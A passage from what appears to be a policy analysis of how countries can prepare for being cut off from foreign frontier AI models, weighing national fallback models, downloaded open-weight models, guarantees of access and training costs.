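The fallback saves the country 30 a year through a lower price, even if the country never uses it, so it pays for itself if it costs less than 30 a year to maintain. On the same scale, running the fallback for 18 days of a 19-day cut-off is worth only about 3. The lower price would therefore be a much stronger reason to have a fallback than protection against a short cut-off.

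The example leaves out other labs, though. If a rival sells a model worth 95 at close to cost, the first lab can charge at most about 5, whether or not the country has its own fallback. Many customers also don't negotiate. Anthropic charged $50 for a million tokens of Fable 5's output, according to Gordon (2026), and a small ministry would presumably have paid that. A national fallback is more likely to lower the price of a large custom agreement, such as a nationwide contract for schools, when few labs are competing for it.

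Anthropic and its customers wanted to keep doing business, but on 12 June the Commerce Department stopped them because of what it thought the models could do in the wrong hands. Neither a country's fallback nor an offer to pay more reduces that risk. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations treats it as settled that the government, not the companies, will decide when a model is too dangerous.

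A fallback still limits the damage from an order cutting off foreign access. It might also weaken the case for such an order, because denying a model to foreigners achieves little if they have something nearly as good. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. But a government worried about attacks next month may accept that and still want controls to delay the spread.

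### What governments could negotiate

When a supplier's government restricts access for security reasons, other countries have to address its security concerns. They can control who uses a model, report misuse, or accept limits on their dealings with a rival power, as the Emirates did.

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to seek standing guarantees of access, like those that cover supplies of energy and weapons. Countries that produce models would publish their grounds for restricting them, consult allies in advance, exempt allied users and offer remedies. They also suggest that national security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in allied countries should keep their access when others lose it. In June, agencies and operators of this kind in the United States were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and those in allied countries were still waiting in July.

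The most useful promise may be a short period of notice. In the table of losses, a country whose fallback needs 14 days to start loses 1,600 in a 19-day cut-off, but would lose 760 with two weeks' warning. However, a government that believes attackers are about to exploit a model is unlikely to wait two weeks. It might more readily promise to leave older models running, as happened in June, because it is usually concerned about the newest ones.

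Nobody can force a superpower to keep a promise of access in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, for a similar reason, despite its alliance with the United States. Still, asking for guarantees takes little effort. Large customers, or several countries buying together, have a better chance of getting them, and American labs with growing foreign revenue have an interest in supporting them. Woodward and Rogoyski note, however, that regulation overrode this commercial interest in June.

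The American government also takes precautions. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

### Is a downloaded model enough?

In a cut-off like June's, a downloaded model gives a country nearly the same protection as a national one and costs far less. This is the strongest objection to national models. By CAISI's estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April, compared with about two years for Apertus at its release. In the bargaining example, if a downloaded model is already worth 50, the country pays 25 for frontier access. A national model that raises the fallback to 60 saves another 5, rather than the 30 it would save if the country had no fallback.

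The objection is weaker for agencies that refuse to run Chinese models, and for languages that the downloaded model handles badly, though fine-tuning can often fix the language problem. It is harder to say what happens if developers stop publishing their models or attach stricter licences. Kan and colleagues describe a hypothetical organisation in 2028 that has to keep its work on its own machines and is stuck with a model from 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski warn, based on an analysis by the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, that China could also restrict its companies' future models, for instance after someone uses one to attack Chinese interests.

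Even if open publishing stopped, a country would have some time. On the earlier estimates, a national programme would need two and a half to three years to overtake a downloaded model that nobody improved. Motif released Motif 3 about 17 months after it became a separate company. A team of that quality could therefore start serious work on the day open publishing stopped and finish before the downloaded model fell behind what a continuous programme would have produced.

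However, the country would need the chips and the team before access was cut off. Thirty researchers at an assumed $300,000 each cost $9 million a year, and a $15 million training run every year would bring the total to $24 million. A government could save most of the $15 million by having the team fine-tune foreign models and pretrain small ones until it needs a large one. The team would then start its first large run without any experience of what goes wrong at that size. Motif also learned from published research and bought help from an American data company, and both might be harder to get once others had stopped sharing.

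### Train a model or use what exists?

Kan and colleagues argue that a country can fully solve the problem of losing foreign access only by pretraining its own model and running it on its own chips. They point out that the government or the labs held back GPT-5.6 and its successor Astra as well as Fable 5, and they expect access to tighten further. They think it plausible that Anthropic and OpenAI will eventually stop selling direct access to their most capable models. They also point to open-weight licences, which are getting stricter.

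Their conclusion depends on the word "fully", and pretraining fails that standard too, because they concede that Korea can't guarantee access to new chips simply by spending more. Pretraining does add the ability to make the next model, which a store of downloaded weights doesn't provide.

In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) put deployment first, arguing that countries that fail to use the best AI will become less able to defend themselves, grow and run public services. They accept that a country needs some domestic computing for health care, security and core administration, but think governments often overstate how much. They also distinguish countries that negotiate their dependence, for example by developing systems jointly with a supplier, from those that adopt a foreign system whole and can't modify or audit it.

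The paper appeared in January, five months before the withdrawal, but the June figures mostly support it. In the example above, a country that uses the frontier model for all but 19 days of the year, with no fallback, gets a total value of 34,600. A country that always uses a model worth 60 a day instead gets 21,900. Avoiding the frontier model gives more value only if cut-offs last more than 146 days a year. This assumes that each lost day does no harm beyond losing the value of that day's service. In an emergency ward or a power grid, one lost day can do lasting harm, so such services need a tested fallback before they adopt a foreign model.

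Woodward and Rogoyski combine the two approaches. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. For critical work, they recommend regularly practising the switch to that model on domestic machines. They also recommend that a country spend tens of millions of dollars a year on independent testing and staff training, on top of the cost of the machines. Their recommendations for countries that start with little capability don't include frontier training.

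Using two suppliers protects against an order like June's only if the same government can't stop both. Pairing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't meet this condition. Pairing either with a Chinese lab does, but it brings other risks. An open-weight model running on domestic machines also meets the condition, whichever country the model came from.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about how long strong open models will stay available. If new ones keep appearing, Song and colleagues are right that most countries would gain more from using AI widely than from training it. If the supply stops for several years, countries with an experienced team and enough chips will be better off, as Kan and colleagues expect. A government can prepare for both outcomes by storing each good open model when it comes out and keeping a small team practised at training models.
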